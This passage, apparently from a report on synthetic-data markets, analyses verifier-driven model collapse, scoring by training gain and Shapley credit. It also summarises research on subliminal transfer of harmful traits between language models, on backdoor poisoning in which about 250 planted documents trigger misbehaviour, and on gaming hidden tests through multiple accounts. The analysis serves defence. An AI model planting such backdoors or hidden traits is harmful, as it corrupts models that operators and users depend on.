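In a lasting market, data are filtered repeatedly. The operator trains a model on accepted data, contributors may use that model or similar ones to write the next batch, and the same judge selects again. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this loop in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. They proved that verified data can improve the estimate at first, but that repeated rounds pull it towards the value built into the verifier. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

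A simplified example shows how a reversal happens. Suppose the true value is 0, the model's first estimate is −5 and the judge's estimate is 3. If each round of filtering and training halves the distance between the model and the judge, the model's estimates are −5, −1, 1, 2 and 2.5. Its error falls from 5 to 1 in the first round, stays at 1 in the second, and then rises towards 3, so an operator who stopped measuring after the first round would see only the improvement.

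Yi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments with linear regression and with a small image model trained on handwritten digits. Both are far simpler than a language model, and how quickly a real market would converge is unknown. But *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, discussed earlier, found a related effect in language models, where the judge became overconfident about answers to hard problems as the model trained on its verdicts.

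In this theory the final error depends on the judge's bias, so buying more data doesn't reduce it. The operator needs information from outside the loop, such as new expert labels or real-world measurements. If the operator measures progress by the judge's approval rate, the market will appear to improve in every round.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A judge that reads one item at a time can't detect some harms, because each item is harmless when read alone. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it produce data unrelated to the trait, and trained a "student" model on those data.

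In one experiment, the teacher preferred owls and produced only sequences of numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time after training, compared with 12% before. In another, the teacher had learned harmful tendencies. Its number sequences passed a filter for numbers with bad associations, yet the student gave harmful replies to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control models. Other language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

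The effect generally failed when teacher and student started from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that if the two began with the same parameters, a small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. The signal is therefore probably a statistical trace of a particular model rather than a meaning that a better judge could read.

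A data market could meet this condition by accident, because many contributors use the same few open models and an operator may train one of those models on the results. A contributor who had tuned a model to please the judge might pass on that tendency along with good answers, without intending any harm. The experiments used simple traits and artificial tasks, so it is unknown how often this would happen in a mixed pool from hundreds of contributors. An operator can reduce the risk by requiring a generator from a different family than the model it plans to train, and can use TOPLOC to check that contributors comply.

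### A few poisoned documents

Contributors can also poison a dataset by planting data to make a model misbehave under particular conditions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

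If a fixed number of malicious items is enough to do harm, an attacker's items are harder to find in a larger market. People had generally assumed that the danger depended on the percentage of bad data, which would make larger datasets safer. In a pool of four million items, the size of SYNTHETIC-2, 250 items are 0.006% of the total. A random audit of 1,000 items would have only a 6% chance of including any of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. The 250 items would also barely change the estimated share of bad items in the pool.

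The behaviour planted in the main experiments was mild: the models produced gibberish after seeing a certain phrase. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the later training that most synthetic data are bought for, Souly and colleagues again found that the effect depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. It isn't known whether the number needed stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour, and later safety training may remove some of the effect.

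Payment rules offer little protection, because an attacker doesn't need to profit and can supply hundreds of good items to build a good record. Operators get more protection by limiting how much of the pool any one new account can supply and recording which contributor sent each item. They can then remove all of a suspect's data and retrain, though this won't work against an attacker with many accounts.

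### Paying for a measured training gain

If a judge's score is a poor guide to the value of data, the operator could pay for the value itself. HackQuest's *DataForge*, a proposal for a Bittensor market that nobody had built when its author posted it, sets out such a scheme. Each miner submits a dataset, and validators train a small standard model on it and test the model on hidden questions. If the model scores B before training and M afterwards, the miner's reward is proportional to the gain,

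Δ = M − B.

The final score is the median of the validators' scores, and the hidden tests change every week. The author argues that contributors can't earn anything from bad data, because they are paid only for data that improve the model.

Paying by training gain can cost about as much as scoring with LLM judges if the reference model is small. The proposal's sample order is for 500 examples. If training and testing a small model on them costs $1, three validators cost $3 per dataset. At the prices quoted earlier, having an LLM judge mark 500 items on five criteria costs between about $0.93 and $10.28. If the reference model has to be large and each run costs $100, scoring the same dataset costs $300.

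Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 questions and training changes whether the model gets 200 of them right. If the dataset is worthless and these changes are pure chance, the measured gain will have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A dataset with a true gain of one point is hard to tell from one with no gain. Lowering the standard error to half a point would require 8,000 questions.

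Taking the median across validators doesn't remove this error if they all use the same questions. Like PolyLink's, the proposal's fines for outlying scores could penalize honest validators, in this case because training runs differ by chance.

Noise also means that worthless data can earn money, despite the promise that they would earn nothing. Miners can't receive negative pay, so a worthless dataset is paid whenever chance makes its measured gain positive. With a standard error of 1.4 points, it is paid for an average gain of 0.56 points, which is 47% of the 1.20 points for a dataset with a true gain of one point. This again rewards contributors for sending cheap, worthless data in bulk. Paying only for gains above, say, three points would stop most of this but would also leave most useful small datasets unpaid.

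### Dividing the credit

Measuring each dataset alone also means paying twice for the same contribution. Suppose A and B submit near-copies that each raise the score by 4 points, and C submits something different that raises it by 3. Together, the three raise the score by 7 points, but their separate gains total 11.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when used alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Loss when removed from the full set | 0 | 0 | 3 |
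| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The second method pays A and B nothing, since either can replace the other. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, to training data. It averages the gain from adding each dataset across every order in which the datasets could arrive. A adds 4 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, for an average of 2. The three values sum to the total gain of 7.

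Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a training run for every possible combination of datasets. For three contributors that is eight combinations, including the empty one, and for 20 it is 1,048,576. Practical versions use a sample of the combinations, which adds more noise. The Shapley value also rewards contributors for submitting the same data again from a second account. If A does this, the 4 points are split three ways and A's two accounts together receive 2.67. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) proposed reducing the payment for datasets that resemble others, but that also reduces the pay of honest contributors who independently produce similar work.

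### Fitting to the test

A training gain is meaningful only if the test that measures it is sound. If all the hidden questions are multiple choice, data that teach the model to handle that format will earn money even if they contain no new knowledge. If some of the test's answer keys are wrong, as in HLE, data that teach the wrong answers to those questions will earn more than data that teach the right ones.

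Hiding the questions gives only partial protection, as ORO's reuse of race problems suggested. HackQuest proposes scoring every 6 to 12 hours and changing the tests weekly, so contributors would get 14 to 28 rounds of feedback on each test. A contributor with several accounts could submit variations and keep whichever scored best. If 100 datasets had no real effect and their scores had a standard error of 1.4 points, the best would appear to improve the model by about 3.5 points by chance.

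A gain can also come from the reference model instead of the data. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, but rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. The training apparently brought out abilities that the model already had. Wrong-answer and random rewards often did nothing for models from other families. The study tested rewards, not purchased text, but it shows how one choice of reference model could make nearly worthless training material look valuable.

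The test would also miss both of the hidden harms described above. A poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase, which a hidden benchmark is unlikely to include. A trait that passes only between models with the same base won't appear in a reference model from another family, but it could still affect the operator's final model.

Measured gain is more useful for checking the judge than for paying individuals. An operator could train one model on a sample of accepted items and another on a random sample of all submissions, then test both on new questions with audited answers. The samples must be the same size, because extra data could hide a difference in quality. Training each model five times takes ten runs, compared with thousands for scoring every contributor. If the accepted items don't produce a better model, the operator is paying for a score that has no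 measurable value to the data user.
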